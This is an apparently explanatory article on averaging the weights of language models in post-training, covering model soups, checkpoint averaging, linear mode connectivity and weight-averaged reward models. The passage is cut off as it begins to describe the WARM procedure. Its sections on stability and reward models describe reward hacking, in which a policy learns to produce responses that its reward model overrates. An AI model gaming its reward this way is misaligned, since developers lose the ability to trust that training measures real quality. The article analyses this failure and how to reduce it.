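# Averaging the weights of reward models, fine-tuned models and preference-tuned models, and what it does for training stability

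## Post-training stages and the kinds of weight averaging

Weight averaging combines several neural networks of the same architecture into one by taking the mean of each parameter across the networks. The parameters, or weights, of a language model are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Two copies of a model that went through different training runs have different values for the same parameters, and averaging those values produces one model of the original size. The averaged model often performs well, but this is not guaranteed. It depends on linear mode connectivity, an empirical property of fine-tuned networks.

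Developers average weights in both pre-training, where a model learns from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one), and post-training, where they turn the model into an assistant. Post-training runs in stages, each with its own objective.

### The stages and their objectives

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) set the pattern for post-training with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. InstructGPT was trained in three steps: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 13,000 prompts, reward model training on human rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

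SFT keeps the next-token loss of pre-training and changes the data to example responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an example of a good response to it, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to that token. Minimising the loss makes the example responses more probable.

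The reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number in place of a next-token distribution. Its training data are pairs: for a prompt $x$, a person preferred response $y_w$ over response $y_l$. The Bradley-Terry model of preferences supplies the link between scores and choices. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores, passed through the logistic function $\sigma$, and the loss is the negative log of that probability:

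$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

with $r_\phi(x,y)$ the score from a reward model with weights $\phi$. A gap of zero corresponds to a coin toss, a gap of 1 to a 73% chance that people prefer the first response, a gap of 3 to 95%. Since only gaps count, the scores have no natural zero, and OpenAI shifted its reward model so that the human-written demonstrations scored 0 on average. The labels are noisy, too. OpenAI's own labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a reward model that fitted every label would have fitted a good deal of noise.

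In the reinforcement-learning stage the language model, now called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy towards higher scores. The objective is the reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

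The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. As Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, increasing $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point but leaves it less room to increase reward.

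Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result: the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty has the closed form $\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is a normalising sum over all possible responses. Nobody can compute that sum in practice. But solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry loss needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. With $h_\theta(x,y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the log-ratio, which is positive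 when the policy finds a response more probable than the reference does, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

At the first step the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$ on every pair. Training then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the current policy orders wrongly.

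Each stage in such a pipeline starts from the weights the previous stage produced, so a single sequence cannot separate a stage's own effect from the effects of earlier stages. For that reason, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five paths, including SFT alone, SFT then DPO, and SFT then reinforcement learning then DPO. Averaging raises the same problem, because if a developer averages several SFT runs and then applies DPO, the final model reflects both steps.

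Post-training recipes have also changed since DPO was at its most popular. Lambert (2026) traces their development in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, from InstructGPT's three steps, through the large-scale reinforcement learning of DeepSeek R1 in 2025, to 2026 recipes that train many specialist models and merge them back into one. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers observes that most leading recipes dropped DPO around the time of R1, and Lambert observes that reward models are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. The 2026 recipes mostly merge models by distillation, which serves the same purpose as weight averaging but requires further training. A student model learns to match the specialists' output distributions on text that the student generated.

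### Across runs, within a run, and back towards the start

Every stage above ends in a set of weights, and a second run with another random seed ends in a different set. The usual practice was to train several, pick the best on held-out data and delete the rest. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, proposed averaging them instead. If $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$ are the results of $k$ fine-tuning runs from the same starting weights $\theta_0$, the model soup is

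$$\theta_{\text{soup}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i$$

The runs may differ in seed, data order or hyperparameters (settings such as learning rate that a developer fixes before training). This formula is the uniform soup. The greedy version sorts the runs by validation accuracy and adds each one only if the average does not get worse on the validation data, so that a single bad run does not spoil the result. Meta's *Souper-Model* (2025) uses "model souping" for any average of models with the same architecture, but a soup in the narrower sense needs a shared starting point.

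Averaging within one run is the older idea and goes back to work by Ruppert and Polyak around 1990. The trainer saves snapshots, or checkpoints, as training proceeds, and averages the last $m$ of them. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018) brought a version of this, stochastic weight averaging, into wide use in deep learning, at almost no extra cost because the checkpoints come from a run that was happening anyway. An exponential moving average (EMA) needs no stored checkpoints, only one running copy. In the notation of the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), the update at step $t$ is

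$$\theta_{\text{EMA}}^{(t)} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{EMA}}^{(t-1)} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta^{(t)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.99$, the average mostly reflects about the last hundred steps, and with $\alpha = 0.999$, about the last thousand. In most uses, the averaged copy is stored separately and does not affect training. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) distinguishes these methods on this basis from optimisers that build the average into the training step.

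The remaining kind is interpolation, usually between a tuned model and the model it started from:

$$\theta_\lambda = \theta_{\text{start}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{start}})$$

The term in brackets is the task vector, the change in weights from fine-tuning, and $\lambda$ sets how much of that change to keep. The result is the original model at $\lambda = 0$ and the tuned model at $\lambda = 1$.

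Developers combine these kinds of averaging. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) averages checkpoints within each of several branches of training and then averages the branches. *Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025) describes a speech model whose final weights are a weighted average of a first SFT stage (5/11), a second SFT stage (5/11) and a DPO model (1/11). If each stage started from the one before, this is equivalent to interpolating twice, and the final model keeps 6/11 of the change made by the second SFT stage and 1/11 of the change made by DPO.

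A prediction ensemble also draws on several models, but it runs all of them on every input and averages what comes out. Because a neural network is not linear in its weights, the average of the outputs and the output of the average are different quantities, though for fine-tuned models they can lie close together. The costs differ far more:

| Method | Training runs | Copies of the weights held at inference | Forward passes per input |
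|---|---|---|---|
| Model soup of $k$ runs | $k$ | 1 | 1 |
| Checkpoint average or EMA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interpolation with the starting model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction ensemble of $k$ runs | $k$ | $k$ | $k$ |

A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, and an ensemble of five takes up 700. An ensemble of reward models also adds computation throughout training, because reinforcement learning runs the reward model on every response the policy samples. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, a paper on averaging reward models, give this linear growth in memory and inference computation as a main reason to average weights instead. Building an ensemble from checkpoints of a single run, as in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025), avoids the extra training runs but not the extra computation at inference.

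### What Meta disclosed about Llama 3

Meta describes the practice in a single sentence, in Section 4.1.5 ("Model Averaging") of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It states that the team averaged models from experiments with "various versions of data or hyperparameters at each RM, SFT, or DPO stage" (RM stands for reward model). This describes averaging across runs, but the sentence's three citations cover a wider range of methods, namely stochastic weight averaging within a run, model soups, and the merging of separately trained expert models.

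The sentence describes part of a recipe that Meta repeated six times. In each round, the team collected new preference annotations, trained a reward model on all the preference data so far, and used it to pick the best of typically 10 to 30 sampled responses per prompt. The team added those responses to the SFT data and, after SFT, ran DPO mainly on the newest preference batches. It used the reward model only to filter responses, not for reinforcement learning. Taken literally, the sentence means that Meta averaged models at up to eighteen points, three per round. Models from one round also wrote training responses for the next, so an early average could influence later models through the data as well.

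Meta does not say how many models went into each average, how they were weighted, or whether it kept every run or only the better ones. It reports no ablation comparing the same recipe with and without averaging. It also makes no claim about stability in the sentence on averaging, though the section just before it describes two changes to the DPO loss that Meta made to stabilise training.

The same paper gives a little more detail about the SFT stage of Meta's image-understanding model. The team ran a sweep over data subsets, learning rates and weight decay, ranked the resulting models, averaged the top $K$ and chose $K$ by evaluating the averages. Meta reports that the averages consistently beat the best single model from the sweep and that averaging made the outcome less sensitive to hyperparameters. The passage gives no figures and covers only one stage of a vision system, but it does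 show what the team thought averaging was for.

### Four things called stability

People who recommend weight averaging use "stability" to mean at least four different things, one of which is lower sensitivity to hyperparameters. Each is measured differently, and an improvement in one implies little about the others.

**Run-to-run variation** is the spread in results when only the seed, the data order or a small hyperparameter setting changes. It is usually measured as the standard deviation of a benchmark score over several seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeated runs of one fine-tuning recipe in which only the seed varied, with a 1,000-item benchmark and deterministic decoding. The sampling error of such a benchmark is about ±3.4 percentage points, and the variation from training was roughly twice as large. In a comparison of two recipes on one run each, the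 difference in scores would have had to exceed that variation to be meaningful.

Estimates of the spread between seeds are unreliable. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained models with several algorithms under identical conditions and tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO scored 49.1% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points over three seeds. At 3 billion, the deviation was 2.0 points over two seeds, which Li interprets as instability that grows with scale. But in a separate sweep at 1.5 billion parameters, Li found a deviation of 2.3 points for plain DPO over five seeds, so the apparent trend may only reflect too few runs. Li also found that a bug in how the training software passed on the seed had made runs with different seeds identical. The reruns after the fix did not cover models with 7 billion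 parameters, so the SFT and DPO results at that size still show a spread of exactly zero.

To test whether averaging reduces this variation, an experimenter has to build several soups from separate sets of runs and compare the spread among the soups with the spread among single runs. One soup that beats its ingredients is evidence about performance, but it doesn't show whether averaging makes results more stable.

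**Oscillation within a run** is the movement of a score from one checkpoint to the next. It is measured as the standard deviation across checkpoints of a single run, or as the gap between the last checkpoint and the average over a window. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives an example from pre-training. At step 10,000, a model with 500 million parameters appeared to gain 2.93 points from an extra phase of training on synthetic data, but averaged over several checkpoints the difference was −0.28, and only two of six checkpoints favoured the extra phase. Averaging scores makes the measurement steadier without changing the model. Checkpoint averaging instead averages the weights, in the hope that the model itself stops depending on the step at which training ended.

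**Drift into reward hacking** is a slower failure, and more compute makes it worse. As reinforcement learning continues, the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates, so the reward keeps climbing while true quality stalls or falls. Detecting this requires a second judge not used in training, such as human raters or a separate reward model. Ramé and colleagues call the second judge's score the control reward and plot it against training steps and against KL divergence from the starting model. The curve typically rises, peaks and then declines. Stability in this sense means a later or higher peak, and a policy could have it even if results vary greatly between seeds.

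**Forgetting** is the loss of abilities that the model had before a training stage, and running the same benchmarks before and after the stage tests for it. InstructGPT's scores on public language benchmarks fell during reinforcement learning, so OpenAI mixed some of the original pre-training objective into the updates. Forgetting does not always occur. Li trained models on mathematics alone and then tested them on three general reasoning benchmarks. At 1.5 billion parameters, no method moved the average score more than 0.29 points from the untuned model's 59.3%. The runs were short and used a low learning rate, which probably limited how much the models could forget.

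## Why an average of fine-tuned models can beat its members

Averaging the weights of neural networks is not guaranteed to produce a useful network. Each layer multiplies its input by weights and then applies a non-linear function, so the output depends jointly on weights in several layers. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute $f(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$, which equals $x$ for every input. One unit has incoming and outgoing weights of $+1$, and the other has incoming and outgoing weights of $-1$. Swapping the two units leaves the function unchanged but reverses the sign at every position in the list of weights. The average of the original and swapped networks therefore has all its weights at zero and outputs zero for every input.

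A large network has a huge number of equivalent orderings like these, and two runs from different random starts are unlikely to reach the same one. *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis (Crisostomi, 2026), develops methods that match up the neurons of independently trained networks before averaging them. Experiments show that models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights can mostly be averaged without such matching.

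### Linear mode connectivity

To find out whether two models can be averaged, one can walk along the straight line between them in weight space and measure the error on the way. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, define the error barrier as the highest error on that line minus the mean error of the two endpoints:

$$\text{barrier}(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{0\le\alpha\le 1} E\big(\alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E(\theta_A) + E(\theta_B)\big)$$

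Two models have linear mode connectivity when the barrier is close to zero. In practice the team accepted anything under two percentage points.

They trained two copies of one randomly initialised image classifier, varying only the data order and random image augmentation. For every network except a very small one, error along the straight line between the two finished copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing, so sharing a random initialisation is not enough. They then trained a single network for a while before copying it and finishing the copies separately. The rise in error vanished if the shared training was long enough, which meant 3% of training for a ResNet-20 on small images and 20% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a benchmark of about a million labelled photographs. Giving the copies a full-length training schedule after the split made no difference in the two networks where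 they tried this, so the result does not come from the copies having less time to drift apart.

Pre-training is a very long shared first part of training. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) compared pairs of networks fine-tuned from ImageNet weights with pairs trained from scratch on the same target data. They found no barrier between the fine-tuned pairs and clear barriers between the from-scratch pairs, even those that shared a random initialisation. On a dataset of clip art, the fine-tuned networks ended 178 units apart in weight space and the from-scratch networks 822. On chest X-rays the difference was much smaller (200 against 255). In the usual picture, pre-training puts the model in a basin, a region of low loss that contains the straight lines between its points, and ordinary fine-tuning keeps it there.

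Most of this evidence comes from image models, and the pattern does not always hold for language tasks. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) examined models fine-tuned for tasks such as paraphrase detection and found that models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model can end up in a few separate basins. Models with a low-loss line between them tended to generalise in the same way to unfamiliar data. A shared start therefore makes linear mode connectivity likely but does not guarantee it, so a developer still has to evaluate the average.

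### The gain on a quadratic loss

Connectivity explains why the average is not useless. Why it should be *better* takes another step. Suppose that all $k$ runs ended in one basin, where the loss is roughly a quadratic bowl around a minimum $\theta^*$:

$$L(\theta) = L^* + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H(\theta-\theta^*)$$

The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives, which describe how steeply the loss rises in each direction. Write each run as the average plus a deviation, $\theta_i = \bar\theta + d_i$. The deviations sum to zero, so when one substitutes and averages over the runs, every term that is linear in $d_i$ disappears. This leaves

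$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} L(\theta_i) = L(\bar\theta) + \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d_i^\top H\, d_i$$

The members' mean loss equals the loss of the averaged model plus a term for the members' spread. If the members lie in a bowl-shaped region of the loss surface, this term cannot be negative, so the averaged model's loss is no higher than the members' mean loss. Its advantage grows as the members spread out along directions in which the loss rises steeply.

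An average of fine-tuned models can beat all its members, but it can also do worse than the best one. In one dimension, with loss $\theta^2$, runs at $-1$ and $2$ have losses of 1 and 4, while their average, $0.5$, has a loss of 0.25. Runs at $1$ and $3$ have losses of 1 and 9, and their average, $2$, has a loss of 4. That is better than their mean loss of 5 but much worse than the better run's loss of 1. In this example, the average can beat every member only when the members lie on different sides of the minimum.

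Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, carry this calculation over to randomly chosen models. If the runs' task vectors have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the expected loss of an average of $k$ models is, to second order,

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \approx L_\infty + \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(H\Sigma)}{2k}$$

The floor $L_\infty$ is the loss after moving the starting model by the mean task vector $\mu$. Averaging more runs does not lower it, because all the runs share $\mu$. The rest of the loss shrinks as $1/k$, so two models remove half of what averaging can remove and five remove 80%. A curve of this shape closely fit the measured losses of 10,866 merged models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, built from specialists in nine domains ($R^2$ above 0.98). Most of the improvement came by the fifth or sixth model.

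Wang and colleagues also found that the loss varied less from one choice of specialists to another as $k$ grew. Part of this apparent gain in stability comes from the experiment's design. With only nine specialists, large selections overlap heavily, and there is only one way to choose all nine.

### Errors that averaging reduces and errors it keeps

The same reasoning works for predictions, and there it shows what limits the gain. Fix an input, and let each of $M$ runs give a prediction that varies around the recipe's typical prediction with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two runs. The variance of the mean prediction adds $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances and divides by $M^2$:

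$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{M\sigma^2 + M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2}{M^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

If four runs have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them reduces the variance to $0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625$ of its original value and the standard deviation to 79%. Sixteen such runs would reduce the variance to 0.53, and adding more could never bring it below 0.5. Four uncorrelated runs would cut it to a quarter. A developer can therefore gain more by making the runs less alike than by adding more similar ones.

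*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) splits the expected squared error of a weight average of $M$ models into the squared bias, the variance divided by $M$, the covariance times $(M-1)/M$, and a term that grows with the squared distance between the weights. The bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction of models trained with the same recipe, and it is the same for the weight average as for a single run. The paper's test case is a set of coloured digits in which colour predicts the label during training and the relation reverses at test time. Runs that rely on colour all make the same mistake, and weight averaging fails on this dataset. Preference data can have the same defect. If the people who label responses favour long ones regardless of quality, every reward model trained on their labels can learn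 that preference, and the average will then have it too.

Ramé and colleagues lower the correlation by averaging separate runs with different learning rates, data orders, augmentations and training lengths, because checkpoints from one run are too similar. This helps only up to a point, since the weights of more varied runs are also further apart. Their two conditions for success are a shared initialisation and a mild range of hyperparameters.

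The variance formula is exact for a prediction ensemble. To see why it carries over to averaged weights, expand the output of run $i$ around the average:

$$f(x,\theta_i) = f(x,\bar\theta) + \nabla_\theta f(x,\bar\theta)^\top(\theta_i-\bar\theta) + O\big(\|\theta_i-\bar\theta\|^2\big)$$

Then take the mean over the runs. The deviations sum to zero, so the first-order terms cancel:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f(x,\theta_i) = f(x,\bar\theta) + O(\Delta^2)$$

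where $\Delta$ is the largest distance from any run to the average. A weight average is therefore a first-order approximation to the ensemble, and the second-order difference falls to about a quarter when the distances halve. Wortsman and colleagues saw this pattern when they averaged pairs of image models. At small learning rates, the soup and the ensemble had similar accuracy. At high ones, where the models had moved far from their start, the ensemble was better. The similarity also did not extend to calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In a comparison with 20 models that differed only in seed, the ensemble improved calibration and the soup did not.

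### Averaging also shortens the update

Everything so far treats averaging as a way to cancel noise. It has a second effect, which comes from geometry alone. Let $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_M$ be the task vectors of $M$ runs, each of length $\ell$ and with the same cosine $c$ between every pair. The length of their mean is

$$\|\bar\tau\| = \ell\,\sqrt{c + \frac{1-c}{M}}$$

This is the square root of the variance formula, with the cosine in place of the correlation. If the vectors are orthogonal, $c = 0$ and the mean has $1/\sqrt{M}$ of their length, which is half for four runs and 29% for twelve. So an average of several fine-tuned models lies closer to the starting model than any of its members does. In the clip-art experiments of Neyshabur and colleagues, a fine-tuned network lay about 157 units from the pre-trained network and 178 from a second network fine-tuned from the same start. If both had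 moved equally far, their midpoint lies about 130 units from the pre-trained network, by Pythagoras' theorem.

A model whose weights have moved less from their starting point has usually forgotten less, and it tends to have a smaller KL divergence from the reference policy. Both are sometimes called stability. But a developer can get both from a single run, by interpolating its weights back towards the starting weights, without training the other models. When an averaged model forgets less than its members, the reason may only be that its weights have moved less.

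Separating the two explanations requires a control. One option is to compare the soup of $M$ runs with a single run interpolated to the same distance from the start ($\lambda = 0.5$ for four orthogonal task vectors), or with a single run whose $\lambda$ was tuned on validation data. The other is to rescale the averaged task vector back to length $\ell$ and check whether the benefit remains. This rescaling is close to the idea behind spherical interpolation.

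The two explanations make different predictions. Suppose each task vector is the sum of a shared part $s$ and a run-specific part $n_i$, and all of these parts are orthogonal. Averaging keeps $s$ at full strength and shortens the run-specific part by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$, whereas interpolating a single run toward the start shrinks both parts by the same factor. If the useful learning is in the shared part, the soup should do better than a single run at the same distance from the start.

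### The original model soups

Wortsman and colleagues' 2022 paper made averaging the weights of separate fine-tuning runs a standard technique. Its main experiment fine-tuned CLIP, a model pre-trained on pairs of images and captions, on ImageNet 72 times with random choices of learning rate, weight decay, number of epochs, label smoothing and augmentation. The team set aside about 2% of the training images to choose which models to average, then tested on the standard ImageNet set and on five shifted sets, which included images such as sketches and unusual views of objects.

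| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy on five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Prediction ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy prediction ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |

The uniform soup of all 72 models was slightly worse than the best single model on ImageNet. The greedy soup, which kept only 5 of the 72, beat that model by 0.65 points. On the distribution-shifted test sets, both soups beat it by about three points or more, and the uniform soup gained the most.

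Shrinkage is a plausible cause of the gain on the shifted sets, because fine-tuning can reduce CLIP's accuracy on unusual images and an average lies closer to the original model. The same group showed a year earlier that interpolating between one fine-tuned model and the original model improves accuracy on shifted data. According to the soups paper, averaging many runs gives larger improvements than that interpolation did, which is some evidence that noise reduction also contributes.

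Its angle measurements are consistent with the quadratic derivation. For pairs of fine-tuned models, the team subtracted the two models' mean accuracy from the accuracy of their weight average. This advantage rose with the angle between the two task vectors, and varying the learning rate, seed or data augmentation produced wider angles.

The gains were smaller in other experiments. With a much larger image model, a greedy soup of 14 of the 58 runs reached 90.94%, against 90.72% for the run that scored best on the held-out images. On four text classification tasks, with 32 runs per task, greedy soups of BERT and T5 (two older language models) scored 0 to 0.8 points higher than the best run. The paper describes the text experiments as preliminary.

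### Merging language models from a common base

Later studies tested averaging on current language models, mostly with members that differ far more than the runs of one hyperparameter sweep. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) started with four instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they collected 12 fine-tuned versions published by others for purposes such as mathematics, Italian, finance and home automation. They merged random subsets of different sizes and tested every result on 16 benchmarks.

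Most of the published versions were worse than the model they came from. A typical one scored 1.11 percentage points below it on average. Merging changed that steadily:

| Number of models averaged | Mean difference from the base model (points) | Share of merges that beat the base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.11 | 25% |
| 2 | −0.02 | 49% |
| 4 | +0.50 | 88% |
| 6 | +0.74 | 100% |
| 12 | +1.02 | 100% |

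The paper calls the method in this table Task Arithmetic, which usually means adding up task vectors with a chosen scale. But the software normalised the sum, so the team tested a plain average. The average did better than five more elaborate methods. TIES, which discards small changes and changes whose signs conflict, gained 0.13 points with twelve models. Two methods that restructure the updates by singular value decomposition lost 2.4 and 5.4 points, and also moved the weights furthest from the base.

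The task vectors in this study were nearly orthogonal, so the mean of twelve was very short. Multiplying it by anything from 0.1 to 1.9 hardly changed the results, and accuracy dropped clearly only at a factor of 10. Without normalisation, the updates were summed instead of averaged, and accuracy fell quickly as the scale rose. Hitit and colleagues themselves say this cancellation is why averaging is robust. The average of twelve scored 2.13 points higher than a typical member, and going back to the base model would recover 1.11 of those points, so shrinkage alone could account for about half the gain. It cannot by itself explain the other point, because a model shrunk all the way back to the base is no better than the base. A single model interpolated part of the way back might also have gained something, but the study reports none.

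Whether the average beats the best member is less clear. The paper reports that it does for three of the four models. But in the same results, some individual versions score above the one listed as best, including 75% of the Qwen3 4B versions, so the listed best cannot be right. For Llama 3.1 8B, which had one unusually strong version, 13% of the two-model merges beat the listed best, but no merge of four or more models did, and the average of all twelve fell 0.58 points short.

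Averaging specialists while keeping every speciality is harder. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged 25 random groups of eight models, each fine-tuned from Mistral-7B on a different task. Only one group stayed within 10% of its members' own scores, and in two-thirds of the groups the worst-affected task lost more than 30%. The damage was uneven in a separate experiment that took a plain average of eight Qwen2.5-7B specialists, each trained on a different language-understanding task. Accuracy fell from 96.0% to 94.5% on sentiment classification, but from 88.0% to 63.2% on detecting duplicate questions. The choice of tasks affected collapse far more than the merging method did. Collapse also correlated strongly with how incompatible the models' internal representations were, and hardly at all with how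 often their weight changes conflicted in sign.

These results seem to contradict the smooth improvement that Wang and colleagues measured, but the two groups made different comparisons. Wang and colleagues tested whether an average of more specialists has a lower loss than an average of fewer, over many choices of specialists. Cao and colleagues compared the average with each specialist on that specialist's own task. An average can be a better generalist than any of its members and still do worse than each specialist on the task it was trained for.

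One reason for the losses is that averaging shrinks the change fine-tuning made for each task. If eight task vectors are orthogonal, their mean contains only one eighth of each task's change. This hurts performance on tasks that needed most of their fine-tuning, but not on tasks the base model could already do. Consistent with this, *Will it Merge?* (2026) reports that performance fell less after merging on tasks where the base model had started out well.

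Better members do not always make a better average, either. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned T5 on seven language tasks for different lengths of time and merged the resulting models. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the fine-tuned models improved from 78.2% to 81.9% on their own tasks, but the merged model lost at least 2.4 points with every method except plain averaging. The paper attributes the loss to late training, when the models mostly memorise a few difficult examples, and finds that merging largely erases what they memorised. Plain averaging stayed low throughout, at about 65%, as one would expect if it discarded most of each update.

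The most relevant case for post-training is the one in which the models differ least. Several runs of one stage, on similar data and with the same objective, are much more like the models averaged in the original model soups than like eight specialists.

### When averaging fails

Runs that move too far apart break the assumption of a single basin. Wortsman and colleagues found error barriers mainly between models fine-tuned at high learning rates. A low learning rate is not the remedy, though, because runs that barely differ have little to gain from averaging. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?*, describe the trade-off with one quantity, the effective noise scale. It is proportional to

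$$\frac{\eta}{B\,(1-m)}$$

for learning rate $\eta$, batch size $B$ and momentum $m$. As it increased, the benefit of merging two networks rose, peaked and then fell. In one image-classification test, networks trained at a learning rate of 0.2 gained a median of 1.2 points from merging and networks trained at 0.01 gained 0.2, although the single networks were about equally accurate at roughly 75%. A small test with a two-layer language model also favoured the larger of the learning rates tried. The best setting for an average may therefore differ from the best setting for a single run, and a sweep that scores only single runs will not reveal it.

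Models with different bases lack the shared start. In *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026) averaged pairs of Qwen models of different sizes, padding the smaller model with neutral weights until the shapes matched. Near-equal averages often collapsed, but Qwen2.5-32B's average score over 16 benchmarks rose from 74.2% to 75.3% when 2% or 4% of the padded 14B model was mixed in. The team tried four mixing ratios and kept the best, so some of the gain may come from the selection. The result is also little evidence about averaging models in equal shares, because the mixture is at least 96% one model.

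A single bad member can also spoil a uniform average. In the one-dimensional example with loss $\theta^2$, nine runs that lie within half a unit of the minimum and average to zero each have a loss of at most 0.25. Adding a tenth run at $\theta = 10$ moves the average to 1, where the loss is 1, worse than any of the nine good runs. The 72-model uniform soup probably fell below the best single model for this reason, since the random search included some poor settings. A greedy soup guards against this by using a held-out score to choose which runs to include, so the protection depends on how reliable that score is. A greedy soup can never score worse than the best single run on the held-out data, so only fresh data can show whether it is better.

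## Averaging reward models

Reward models are an obvious candidate for weight averaging because much of their error varies from run to run. Some of this variation comes from label noise, since annotators disagree so often that many labels are close to arbitrary. A network can fit those labels only by memorising individual pairs, and which pairs it memorises depends on chance factors such as the order of the data.

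Reward models also have to score text that differs from their training data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models vary from run to run on such text. They pre-trained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times. On held-out pairs from a summarisation dataset, the 25 reward models of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pre-training seeds each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Disagreement grew further during reinforcement learning, as the policy's summaries moved away from the training data. Validation accuracy therefore doesn't capture most of the run-to-run variation that matters.

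Choosing responses by their score also selects for error. Suppose that a response's true quality has variance 1, that the reward model adds an independent error with variance $s^2$, and that both are normally distributed. The highest-scoring of $N$ responses then has an expected quality of

$$\frac{m_N}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, about 1.77 for $N = 16$. With $s^2 = 1$, the chosen response is 1.25 standard deviations better than average, and the reward model overrates it by another 1.25. If six runs have errors with a correlation of 0.5, averaging their scores cuts the error variance to 0.58. The chosen response's quality rises to 1.40, and the overrating falls to 0.82.

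In this simple picture, stronger selection never lowers true quality. Reward hacking requires another condition, such as errors that grow as responses move away from the training data. Reinforcement learning creates this condition because the policy keeps changing in whatever direction raises its score.

### The WARM procedure

WARM, short for weight averaged reward models, is the best-known attempt to exploit this. Ramé and colleagues proposed it at Google DeepMind in January 2024 and described it as the first use of weight averaging for reward modelling. (WARP, a later method, averages policies.) They built it as follows:

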